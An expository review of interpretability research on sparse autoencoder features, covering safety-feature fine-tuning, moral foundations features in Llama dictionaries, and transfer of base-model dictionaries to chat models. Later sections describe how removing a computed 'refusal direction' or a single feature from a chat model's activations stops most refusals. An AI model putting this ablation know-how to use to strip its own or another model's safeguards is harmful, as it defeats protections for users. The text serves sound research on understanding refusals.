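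The argument for using features is geometric. Suppose safe and unsafe responses differ in r separate ways, such as refusing and protecting privacy. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a single direction that mixes all r differences, so r − 1 directions are missing however much data one collects. Wang and colleagues' proof that features can recover all r assumes that each concept has its own feature, with little interference from others. A dictionary whose supposed cruelty feature tracks a spelling falls short of that assumption.

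The labels come in when Wang and colleagues check what the chosen features mean. A program fetches each feature's label from Neuronpedia through the API. It passes the label to Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model that runs on their own computer, and asks whether the feature has to do with AI safety. The prompt has a broad list of examples, from violence and privacy leaks to moral judgment, and adds that the list is not complete. There are eight categories:

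- harmful content
- deception
- privacy leakage
- inappropriate advice
- emotional manipulation
- bias
- safety boundaries, such as refusals
- moral judgment

The program is supposed to end by compiling statistics on how many features are relevant to safety, but the paper gives no total, overall or by category. It lists five example features. One is labeled "Moral judgments and ethical considerations", another is labeled "Governance and ethics in research", and the other three concern personal information, data privacy and legal regulation. The five features come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18. The main experiments used layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and every fifth layer from 10 to 30 of the two larger models, so none of the examples comes from a layer they used.

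Qwen reads only the label, so any error in the label affects its judgement. Nothing in the labels would lead it to reject the "cruelty" feature that promotes "Cr" or the "morality" feature that promotes "width". It would also miss a harm feature mislabelled as a comma feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, citing earlier work which found that automatic labels can have high recall but poor precision. Such labels fit the passages where the feature is active but also many where it is not.

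It is unclear how much such errors affect the trained models. An appendix describes sorting by label as part of the pipeline for identifying features, but the printed algorithm goes directly from the activation differences to the decoder directions, without this step. If the printed algorithm is accurate, a bad label affects the explanation of the result but not the result itself.

SAILS does produce models that refuse harmful requests. On Gemma 2 9B, 99.6% of its responses to a test set of harmful prompts counted as safe, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA and 92.2% for training all the weights. Some refusals change the subject, which the paper lists as a refusal pattern. When asked for instructions on smuggling drugs across borders, one SAILS model asked who the user's favourite superhero was.

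To test whether the features cause safe behaviour, Wang and colleagues multiplied the strengths of the top 50 safety-relevant features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B by factors between 0 and 2.5 while the model answered harmful prompts. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.42 with unchanged strengths to 0.28 at a factor of 2.5, and it rose when they turned the features down. The change in both directions supports their claim, since we wouldn't expect a model that was merely breaking down to behave so regularly. But Δ ignores the sign of the difference, so the 50 may include features that are more active on harmful responses than on safe ones, and it's not obvious why amplifying those should help. A run with 50 random features would also have been useful for comparison. Because the test changed all 50 features together, it can't confirm the label of any single one.

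*SAFER* (2025) uses a similar method for reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training. It finds the features whose strength differs most between the preferred and the rejected response to a safety-related prompt, has GPT-4o rate each feature's relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the top score of 5. This filter is stricter than Qwen's yes-or-no question, but it still relies on one language model's interpretation of each feature.

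Meng and colleagues use a language model to filter Neuronpedia's labels. It scores each label on whether the activating passages share a pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether the passages support it. They then use the labels that pass to train Gemma 3 models to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. With 48,000 training examples, the best of these models agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52% of new features at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. Agreement was 56% among features that had passed a stricter filter, and 80.5% among the features in that group with low index numbers, which Gemma Scope 2's training method favours.

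A description can match a Neuronpedia label and still be wrong, as Meng and colleagues point out. But a description that doesn't depend on the passages could help check a feature like the one for "cruelty", where the passages probably caused the labelling model's mistake. It could also repeat the mistake, because the models that write these descriptions were trained on Neuronpedia's labels.

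## Moral foundations in the Llama dictionaries

The results of searching feature labels for moral words depend on how good the labels are. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California, started from the models' activations instead. They had models read short descriptions of wrongdoing, measured how the residual stream differed between kinds of wrong, and looked for dictionary features that pointed in the same directions as these differences. They labeled the features only after finding them.

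The study covered seven base models and their chat versions. It also used dictionaries for four of these 14 models: the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory on which morality rests on several different kinds of intuition. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed it. The standard version has five foundations:

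- Care, the dislike of others' suffering, which cruelty violates
- Fairness, a concern for justice and rights, which cheating violates
- Loyalty to one's group, which betrayal violates
- Authority, respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, which subversion violates
- Sanctity or purity, which degradation and contamination violate

Proponents later suggested Liberty as a sixth foundation, but Yu and colleagues use five. The theory calls Care and Fairness "individualizing" foundations and the other three "binding" ones, because those three hold groups together. Haidt and Graham found that American liberals put most weight on Care and Fairness, while conservatives give all the foundations about equal weight.

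The main rival to moral foundations theory is the Theory of Dyadic Morality, by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, which holds that every moral judgment is based on a perception that someone is harming someone else. On this view, people who condemn a harmless but disgusting act still see a victim in it. Researchers also disagree about whether the two groups of foundations apply outside Western countries, and whether people's foundations shape their politics or the reverse. A person searching a dictionary can use moral foundations theory without settling these disputes, since it offers a list of moral concerns to look for and texts that psychologists have already tested on people.

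Those texts are the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that each violate a single foundation. People rate them from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives these examples: a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform (Care), a boy jumps a queue because his friend works there (Fairness), an American ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid Americans are (Loyalty), an employee undermines the boss's ideas in front of others (Authority), and a morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body (Sanctity).

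The set also has scenes in which someone breaks a social norm without doing anything immoral. Psychologists use these for contrast. *Moral conformity in a digital world*, for instance, included them because earlier studies had found that people give in to social pressure more readily on such norms than on moral ones.

### From vignettes to features

The original set has only about 130 vignettes, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style until each category had about 200. In one new Care vignette, a teenager laughs loudly as someone fumbles with groceries. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 people, mainly doctoral students, rated how wrong the behavior was in a mix of old and new ones. The originals averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference small enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence.

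The next step was to run the vignettes through each model and record the residual stream vector h at the last token. For Care, the direction at a given layer is

v = mean of h over Care vignettes − mean of h over social-norm vignettes

divided by its own length, so that only the direction remains. This is called a difference-in-means vector. The subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as the opening words "You see a man" and the fact that somebody is misbehaving. Ideally, what remains is whatever makes the Care scenes a matter of care.

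Yu and colleagues then compared v with the decoder direction of every feature in the layer's dictionary. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For each foundation, they kept the ten features with the highest similarity at each layer.

The toy dictionary from earlier shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Its features were "cruelty" at (1, 0), "animals" at (0, 1) and "contract law" at (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the Care vignettes average (2.5, 1.2) and the social-norm vignettes average (0.5, 0.6). The difference is (2.0, 0.6), and dividing it by its length gives about (0.96, 0.29). The similarities are then 0.96 for cruelty, 0.29 for animals and −0.80 for contract law. Cruelty comes first, as it should, but animals comes second only because more of the Care vignettes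 had animals in them. In a real dictionary with 131,072 features, features for any topic that is more common in the Care vignettes than in the social-norm ones can reach the top ten.

Ranking features by cosine similarity also ignores when they are active. It uses only the decoder direction, so a feature could rank highly without being active on any vignette. SAILS instead compares how strongly features activate on safe and unsafe text, so a feature that is never active on that text cannot score well. This matters less if the aim is to find directions for steering, but it makes the labelling step more important, because no earlier step checks what the features respond to.

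To find which layer's features fit best, Yu and colleagues averaged the similarities of the top three features for each foundation. The averages peaked at layer 15 in the Llama chat model and layer 19 in the base model. These are neighboring layers in the paper's sample, which includes only every fourth layer from 3 to 27. The averages were well above a random baseline, which is needed because, as with the promoted tokens earlier, the best of so many matches would be above zero by chance.

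### What the labelled features respond to

To label the candidates, Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 random documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, through the model. For each feature, they took the 40 documents with the strongest activation, extracted up to 64 tokens on either side of the peak, and gave the passages to GPT-5.1. They instructed it to write a neutral description first, then assign a moral foundation only if the passages strongly supported one and answer "none" otherwise. They also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1.

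Three psychology experts and two computer science students then reviewed every feature to which GPT-5.1 had assigned a foundation. They checked the passages against the standard definitions, corrected about 8% of the cases, and dropped a few interpretations that mentioned things not in the passages. None of the Neuronpedia labels discussed above has had this much human checking. Still, the reviewers started from GPT-5.1's answers, which makes agreement easier, and they did not look at features it had classified as non-moral, so they could not have found moral features that it missed.

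The resulting tables list 26 features for the Llama chat model and 17 for the base model. The chat table has 12 for Authority, 10 for Care, two for Fairness and two for Sanctity. The base table has 10 for Care, four for Authority, two for Sanctity and one for Fairness. Neither has any for Loyalty. There were up to 350 candidates per model (ten features per foundation at each of seven layers), so only a small share of the features closest to a moral direction have a moral label in the tables, though the tables may be incomplete.

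The table below includes some of the best and worst features. The last column gives the subject of the passage the paper prints for each feature.

| Model | Layer | Feature | Foundation | Confidence | Label | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 23 | 44,965 | Care | 0.93 | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity | Maggots killing rabbits |
| Chat | 15 | 41,465 | Care | 0.90 | Descriptions of large-scale suffering and atrocities | Nazi concentration camps |
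| Chat | 27 | 88,535 | Care | 0.79 | Protect-and-care body-harm discussions | Defenders of Scotland |
| Chat | 7 | 35,014 | Authority | 0.86 | Rules limited by higher moral or legal norms | Authority as a service to others |
| Chat | 19 | 90,260 | Authority | 0.90 | Organizational management systems, methods, and processes | Maintenance plans |
| Chat | 3 | 96,957 | Authority | 0.86 | Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles | An assistant professor |
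| Chat | 7 | 61,385 | Fairness | 0.86 | Evidence strength, grading, and quality of studies | Screening adults for obesity |
| Chat | 15 | 127,154 | Sanctity | 0.78 | Health, immunity, and purity-from-disease discourse | How the body breaks down a drug |
| Base | 23 | 44,965 | Care | 0.86 | Children's vulnerability, harm, and protection issues | Families feeding and clothing children |
| Base | 27 | 88,535 | Care | 0.79 | Health effects of environmental exposures and descriptions of altruist values | Light therapy; a Confucian virtue |
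| Base | 23 | 64,586 | Care | 0.71 | Commemoration and honoring significant human achievements or battles | A war memorial in Greece |

The features for suffering are the most convincing. Four of the ten Care features in the chat table concern atrocities, massacres or tragedies, and each comes from a different layer. One printed passage, though, contains little more than the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*, so that feature may respond partly to the word "massacre".

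Authority is much weaker. Only one of its 12 chat features, about rules limited by higher norms, is clearly about when people should obey. Most of the others concern organisations, job titles, official guidance and experts giving advice. One is for the word "assistant", which has no bearing on whether employees should defer to their boss. Assigning "Evidence strength, grading, and quality of studies" to Fairness is even harder to defend. Grading medical evidence has nothing to do with cheating or rights, though GPT-5.1 may have connected grading with impartial judgment. The reviewers saw more text than the paper prints, so some of these assignments may look better in full, but it is hard to imagine which passages about study quality would have passed a strict check.

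GPT-5.1's stated confidence doesn't help distinguish good assignments from bad ones. The evidence-grading feature and the assistant feature both have a confidence of 0.86, the same as a feature about preventing child abuse.

Yu and colleagues attribute the absence of Loyalty to the size of the web sample, which may have contained too few suitable passages. The sorting may also be partly responsible. The passages about the war memorial and the heroes and heroines who defended Scotland both concern sacrifice for one's country, which comes under Loyalty in the definitions GPT-5.1 received, but it assigned both features to Care. An earlier version of the paper suggests another reason. When Yu and colleagues measured how well the Llama chat model separated posts about different foundations, Loyalty and Authority were almost identical, at a distance of 0.007, compared with 1.661 for Loyalty and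 Care. If the Loyalty and Authority directions nearly coincide, they may well share many of their closest features, and GPT-5.1 could have assigned those to Authority.

Yu and colleagues also describe one feature inconsistently. To show that Care divides into finer concepts in the chat model, their text cites layer 19 feature 90,260 for emotional distress and layer 23 feature 44,965 for physical suffering. The second example agrees with their table, but the first is the organisational management feature, which the table assigns to Authority and illustrates with maintenance plans. They may have meant feature 37,235, also at layer 19, which has a label about traumatic tragedies and collective suffering. But that feature would not clearly illustrate the distinction between physical and emotional suffering, since tragedies such as school shootings involve both.

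### Two numbers that should not match

Features 44,965 at layer 23 and 88,535 at layer 27 appear as Care features in both the chat table and the base table. The chat dictionaries are Arditi's and the base dictionaries are from Llama Scope, so two groups trained them separately. A feature's number is its position in the dictionary, which depends on the random values at the start of training. The same number can therefore refer to unrelated concepts in separately trained dictionaries. Numbers carry over when someone continues training an existing dictionary, as Google DeepMind did for the Gemma 3 chat models, but Arditi's dictionaries are not a continuation of Llama Scope.

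Features could share a number by coincidence. A match needs a chat feature and a base feature from the same layer. At layer 23 each table has four features, giving 16 possible pairs. At layer 27 the chat table has two features and the base table has one, giving two pairs. All seven layers together have 64 pairs. Both dictionaries have 131,072 features, so each pair has a 1 in 131,072 chance of sharing a number. The expected number of matches is 64/131,072, or about one in 2,000, and the chance of two or more is about one in nine million.

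So something probably went wrong when Yu and colleagues ran the models or prepared the tables. They might have loaded the same dictionary for both models at these layers, but then the passages for feature 44,965 would probably be similar, and one row has dying rabbits while the other has families clothing their children. The tables would probably also share more than two features if they came from a single dictionary. Or someone may have copied feature numbers from one table to the other while keeping the right labels, or a script may have mixed up two lists of results.

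Readers can narrow this down by opening feature 44,965 at layer 23 of each dictionary on Neuronpedia and checking which one responds to suffering and whether either responds to children in need. Until someone does, the two base rows are unreliable, and there is some doubt about whether the other 15 come from the dictionary they are attributed to.

### Steering answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues treat steering as their main evidence that the features are morally relevant and use the labels only as a readable summary, which is sensible given the labels. They steered each model while it answered the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard 36-item survey. In one method, they added the difference-in-means vector, also called the dense vector because it isn't restricted to a few features. In the other, they added the decoder directions of the ten closest features.

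The model rates each item from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5 scores 4.4. Yu and colleagues repeated the survey at several steering strengths, positive and negative, and fitted a straight line to the scores of the foundation they were steering, where a steeper line means more influence.

With the dense vector, the Llama chat model's slope was 0.239 for Care, 0.191 for Fairness and 0.187 for Sanctity, but only 0.081 for Loyalty and 0.041 for Authority. At a strength of 2, the highest in this test, the Care score would rise by about half a point on the five-point scale. The Care vector comes from descriptions of people being cruel, yet adding it makes the model endorse caring more strongly. The vector therefore seems to represent Care as a topic or concern, including both kindness and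 cruelty.

The ten features had a steeper slope than the dense vector in 17 of 20 cases (five foundations in each of four models). Based on a line fitted through all 20 cases, the features' slopes were about 2.6 times those of the dense vector. The earlier version reported that in the Llama chat model, the slope rose from 0.239 to 0.523 for Care, from 0.081 to 0.301 for Loyalty and from 0.041 to 0.234 for Authority. It also reported that the dense vector usually did better than the features in Qwen2.5 7B, so the advantage may not extend to every model.

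Yu and colleagues suggest that the gains on Authority and Loyalty are large because chat training rewards models for following instructions and being helpful. These behaviours resemble obedience and loyalty, so on this account both values become part of the model's representation of ordinary social behaviour. Subtracting the social-norm vignettes then removes much of their signal from the dense vector, and individual features recover it.

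A simpler explanation for at least part of the advantage is that the ten features add up to a longer vector. Each decoder direction has length 1, as does the dense vector. Ten directions at right angles to one another, added at the same strength, sum to a vector √10, or about 3.2, times as long. The comparison is fair only if this sum is scaled down to the length of the dense vector. But extra length would multiply every foundation's slope by roughly the same factor, and the observed factors for Llama are 2.2 for Care, 3.7 for Loyalty and 5.7 for Authority. So length might account for the average gain, while the differences between foundations need another explanation, such as the one Yu and colleagues propose.

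A more serious gap is that Yu and colleagues did not report steering with random features. Their random baseline applies only to the cosine similarities. Without a steering control, it's hard to know how much of a slope is due to the features' moral content, especially because each foundation's slope comes from the layer where its score rose most steeply. A random direction is about as likely to raise the Care score as to lower it, so if the seven layers were independent, at least one would show a rise 127 times out of 128. Yu and colleagues also require the scores to lie close to a straight line, but small pushes in any direction tend to have proportional effects, so random directions might often pass this test too. The size of the slopes could still set the chosen features apart, and steering with ten random features at the same layers and strengths would show whether it does.

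The slope also measures only the foundation being steered, so steering that made the model agree more with every item would count as a success for all five foundations.

Steering reduced general ability, which Yu and colleagues measured with 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the usual size of the residual stream at the steered layer. The Llama chat model scored 65.2% without steering. Its score fell by 3.4 points at −0.2, the strongest negative setting for the features, and by 1.6 points at +0.1. The base model's score fell by 1.3 points at −0.2.

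Steering with the dense vector reduced the chat model's general ability less than steering with the ten features did. The model lost 0.6 points at a strength of −0.2 and 2.85 points at −0.4, which is still less than it lost with the features at −0.2. This would be expected if the ten features together change the activations more than the dense vector does, though the tests used slightly different layers. A fairer comparison would measure how many points of general ability the model loses under each method for the same change in moral score.

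A loss of 3.4 points is tolerable for a research tool, but it means the features affect more than moral opinions. MMLU also doesn't measure most of the changes that matter in a moral setting. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test thoroughly whether steering changes refusals, bias or toxicity. Their evidence is therefore about how a model answers a survey, and a model could rate compassion more highly without acting differently when a user asks for help with something cruel.

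### Comparing the base and chat models

Yu and colleagues report that chat training changes which foundations have the closest features. These are Fairness and Loyalty in the Llama base model, and Care and Sanctity in the chat model. Safety training might explain the change, because it teaches a model to avoid harm and to refuse requests for degrading material.

But the comparison changes the dictionary as well as the model. OpenMOSS trained the base dictionaries on SlimPajama with TopK. Arditi trained the chat ones on a mixture that includes conversations and some harmful advice, with BatchTopK, a variant that ranks feature strengths across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token separately. Any of these differences could affect how close the nearest features are to a direction. For example, a dictionary trained on more harmful advice might have more features for people getting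 hurt, and some of these would lie close to the Care direction. The similarity for Care would then be higher even if chat training had not changed the model's own Care direction. The difference between the peaks at layers 15 and 19 could also come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

The labels don't support the shift either. Fairness and Loyalty supposedly have the closest features in the base model, but the base table has one Fairness feature and no Loyalty features, while ten of its 17 entries are for Care. The counts in the two tables also can't be compared directly, because the base table includes six features with a confidence of 0.71 or lower and the chat table has none below 0.78. If the two shared numbers mean that one dictionary was used for both models, the comparison would have a different problem, because the dictionary would fit one model better than the other.

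One could avoid the confound by running a single dictionary on both models, provided that it reconstructs both well enough, or by training two dictionaries on the same text with the same rule. Yu and colleagues also compare base and chat models without a dictionary. They build difference-in-means vectors separately from each model's activations, using the same vignettes and arithmetic, so a difference in the results can't come from dictionary training.

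The paper projects Reddit posts, which people had already labelled by moral foundation, onto these vectors. It measures how far posts about one foundation, such as Care, lie from other posts along that foundation's direction. In the paper's earlier version, which covered only chat models, this separation was low to moderate through most of Llama and rose sharply in the last four layers, 28 to 31. The feature similarities peak at layer 15, so which layer seems to represent morality depends on the measure. Part of the late rise may simply be due to residual stream vectors getting longer with depth.

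Steering with the dense vectors gives a more direct comparison. In all seven base models, adding the vector for any of the five foundations at the best layer raised that foundation's score. The chat models had the same result in 33 of 35 cases, with both exceptions in one Qwen3 model. Choosing the best layer inflates these totals, but it does so for both base and chat models.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the effect carries over to a different theory of values. They made a vector that points from the Authority vignettes to the Care vignettes and steered with it while each model answered Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures values such as tradition and benevolence. Based on earlier research on people, steering towards Care should raise universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence, and lower tradition and conformity.

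Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B moved in the predicted direction on all six measures from this questionnaire, and the chat model moved further on every one. Its slope for universalism was 0.354, compared with 0.193 for the base model, and its slope for conformity was −1.205, compared with −0.231. On a seventh measure, a single question about political ideology, both moved slightly towards conservative, contrary to the prediction.

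In Llama, the contrast between Care and Authority is already present in the base model but has more influence on the chat model's answers. Some of this difference may arise because base models are worse at answering questionnaires. Chat training doesn't have this effect in every model. Qwen2.5 7B shows the reverse, with a universalism slope of 0.912 in the base model and 0.040 in the chat model. In Mistral 7B, on all seven measures, the base model moved the wrong way and the chat model moved the right way.

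## Whether features learned from base models persist in chat models

Most of the open dictionaries, including all of Llama Scope and nearly all of Gemma Scope, were trained on base models, but it is chat models that refuse requests and give moral advice. Researchers therefore often run a base-model dictionary on a chat model and assume that a feature labeled "cruelty" still represents cruelty there.

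Chat training could undermine this assumption in several ways. The base dictionary might reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. It might reconstruct them well, but with features that are active in new contexts, which would make their old labels misleading. The chat model might also have learned concepts for which the base dictionary has no feature. Most of the evidence concerns reconstruction, which is the easiest to test because it doesn't require judging what a feature means.

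### How well base dictionaries rebuild chat activations

Researchers mostly use two measures. Explained variance compares the dictionary's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Guessing the average scores 0%, and anything worse than that is negative.

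Loss recovered measures how much the errors matter to the model. A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To test a dictionary, one replaces the activations at its layer with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and measures the loss again. One also measures the loss with the activations set to zero, which is about as much damage as a bad dictionary normally does. Then

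loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with dictionary) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

In July 2024, researchers used these measures on three small or medium-sized models. The chat version of Mistral 7B had a loss of 1.70 on the Pile, which rose to 10.37 when they replaced its layer 16 activations with zeros. When they used the base dictionary's reconstructions instead, the loss was 1.80, so the dictionary recovered 8.57/8.67, or 98.85%, of the increase in loss. A dictionary trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%.

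| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma 1 2B | Chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |
| Gemma 1 2B | Base model | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |

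The two Mistral dictionaries score almost equally on loss recovered, partly because zeroing a layer is so destructive that nearly any reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The base dictionary added 0.10 to the loss and the chat dictionary added 0.08. They differ more clearly on explained variance. In Qwen, which dictionary is better depends on the measure, which can happen if the base dictionary's errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers.

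For the first Gemma 2B, the dictionary trained on the base model failed completely on the chat model. The researchers traced this to the weights, which differ more than usual between the two versions.

The table also leaves out the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely long vectors, mainly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. Including them lowered the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral chat from 60.9% to 32.2%. Further training on 5 million tokens from the chat model raised it to 65.4%. Training the chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

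Pile documents differ from the text a chat model normally reads and writes. On replies that Mistral chat wrote itself, its normal loss was 0.16, and using the chat and base dictionaries raised it to 0.46 and 0.49, respectively. Both dictionaries still recovered more than 97% of the loss, but roughly tripling the loss is a large change. Both were trained on the Pile, so the type of text seems to have been a bigger problem here than the choice of model.

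*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extends these tests to models that others had finetuned on mathematics and code. On a mathematics version of Mistral 7B, the base model's dictionary added 0.16 to the loss, compared with 0.15 on the base model itself. On a Python version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, it added 4.21, compared with 0.51 on the base model. The average cosine similarity between the base and finetuned models' activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so measuring this similarity might be a simple way to predict that a dictionary won't transfer.

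Dictionaries trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model seem to work about as well on the chat model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to use Gemma Scope on the chat model, but it has only base dictionaries at that size. On about 409,000 tokens of web text, replacing activations with the reconstruction added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. They conclude that the dictionary transfers, and it does in the sense that the two increases are similar. But an added loss of 0.86 reduces the typical probability of the correct next token to about 42% of its usual value, so this dictionary damages both models considerably. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues released chat dictionaries specifically so that people could compare them with the base ones.

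Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on SlimPajama for six base models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. Moving from web text to real conversations, still with the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5% (presumably percentage points). Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter as many training tokens.

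Llama 3.1 8B was one of the six models. Llama Scope also used SlimPajama and TopK, so it probably reconstructs the activations of Llama's chat version acceptably well. The result may not hold for every new model, since Tawfeek had to retrain the base dictionaries for the Gemma 4 E4B chat model.

### Features that become active in new places

A dictionary can pass these tests even if some of its features change meaning between the two models. One way to check a single feature is to run the same text through both models, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, and correlate the results. A feature that responds to the same tokens in both models has a correlation close to 1.

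*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports this correlation for a sample of 1,000 ordinary features per model. The average was 0.958 for Mistral and its mathematics version but 0.39 for Gemma and its Python version, though about a tenth of the Gemma features scored above 0.8. Some features may therefore persist even when the dictionary as a whole does not transfer.

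The same project compared each feature's direct logit effects in the two models and found an average similarity of 0.952 even for Gemma. According to a later note on the post, this mainly shows that the output layer has hardly changed, because the decoder direction comes from the dictionary and is identical in both cases. A feature's list of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia would therefore look about the same for a chat model even if the feature activated on completely different texts.

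Steering is a better test of whether a base feature still has its effect. To find features connected with biological weapons, Farrell and colleagues discarded every feature active on more than about 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on weapons-related biology papers. Whenever one of the top features activated in the chat model, they set its strength to a fixed negative number. When they did this with ten features from a base dictionary at layer 3, the chat model lost much of its ability to answer questions about hazardous biology.

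They also ran a control that the moral foundations experiments lacked, using the same ten features as triggers but pushing the activations along the directions of random features. The model then kept much more of its knowledge of hazardous biology, and its loss on ordinary text rose more, so the directions learned from the base model had a specific effect in the chat model. It would be risky to assume the same for moral features, because chat training is more likely to change how a model responds to cruelty than what it knows about viruses.

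Galichin and colleagues argue that such changes, which they call feature drift, are common. They ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were about 13% of tokens in early and late layers and 17% in the middle. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. The ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, this would mean that between 18 and 67 were active in both.

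The base dictionary still reconstructed these chat activations with 30–70% of the error from substituting the base model's activations, so it captures part of what chat training changed.

Some active features will inevitably change on tokens chosen because their activations differ, and the weakest of 100 active features probably switch on and off easily. A useful comparison would be the overlap in active features between pairs of base-model activations that are equally far apart for some other reason. A different set of active features also doesn't imply that any feature has a new meaning. If a cruelty feature is active on a sentence in the base model but not in the chat model, the chat model may just represent that sentence as less about cruelty. Showing that a feature's meaning has drifted requires finding it active in a new kind of context, which Galichin and colleagues looked for in refusals.

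### The text a dictionary learns from

Refusals are useful for testing dictionaries because researchers already know of a direction that controls them. Andy Arditi and others found in 2024 that a single "refusal direction" in a chat model can be computed by subtracting its mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. A dictionary that covers chat behaviour well should be able to express the refusal direction with a few features.

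In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who also ran the July 2024 tests, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Both dictionaries had the same number of features, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. They trained one on Pile documents wrapped in conversation formatting and the other on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

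The two dictionaries differed modestly on the usual measures. On conversations, the Pile dictionary explained 75.4% of the variance and the conversation dictionary explained 81.2%. But it took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation dictionary did.

In the conversation dictionary, the two features whose activation rose most on harmful instructions were active on the markers at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses, and one often involved sexual content. The corresponding Pile features were hard to connect with refusals. One was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so Kissane and colleagues interpret it as "referring to harm" in general. Removing the best conversation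 feature from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction, while removing the best Pile feature was less effective.

Their explanation is that web text often mentions bombs but rarely contains a request for help building one. A dictionary of about 32,000 features is too small to include one for something so rare.

They then trained the same two kinds of dictionary on the base model. The base dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat dictionary trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this purpose. Galichin and colleagues, who studied more and larger models, similarly found that most of the loss in reconstruction came from the change of text.

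This affects how to read the published suites. The chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B combine a chat model with wrapped web documents, the combination that did badly here. Kissane and colleagues copied the wrapping from Lieberum and colleagues. Llama Scope uses neither a chat model nor conversations, while Goodfire's dictionaries use both. Some direct evidence about Gemma comes from Krzyzanowski, who found before this project that the refusal direction was spread over many features in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the 2B model.

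The experiment used one very small model and one dictionary per condition, and wider dictionaries might do better. But if the explanation is right, base dictionaries should capture some moral concepts well and others poorly. They are likely to have features for cruelty and fairness, which people discuss all over the web, but should do worse on the concept of a user asking the model for help with something cruel, which rarely comes up in web text.

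### Refusals before and after chat training

Models refuse some harmful instructions even before chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The base and chat models each refused only about 3% of harmless instructions.

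In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base and chat versions seem to refuse requests through the same mechanism. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing the direction nearly ended its refusals. In the first Llama 7B, however, removing the direction didn't work. Its refusals were short and blunt, and steering often made it say it didn't understand the request.

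One possible reason is that the first Llama was trained almost entirely on text written before ChatGPT existed, while newer base models have probably been trained on many ChatGPT refusals. Google also filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and Qwen's developers have mixed instruction data into theirs. Chat data in pretraining can't be the full explanation, since Pythia 12B, a base model trained only on the Pile, still refused 13% of the harmful instructions. But a dictionary should transfer more easily from a "base" model that has already been trained on chat data. Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries lost very little quality on the Qwen2.5 chat models, and they give the same explanation.

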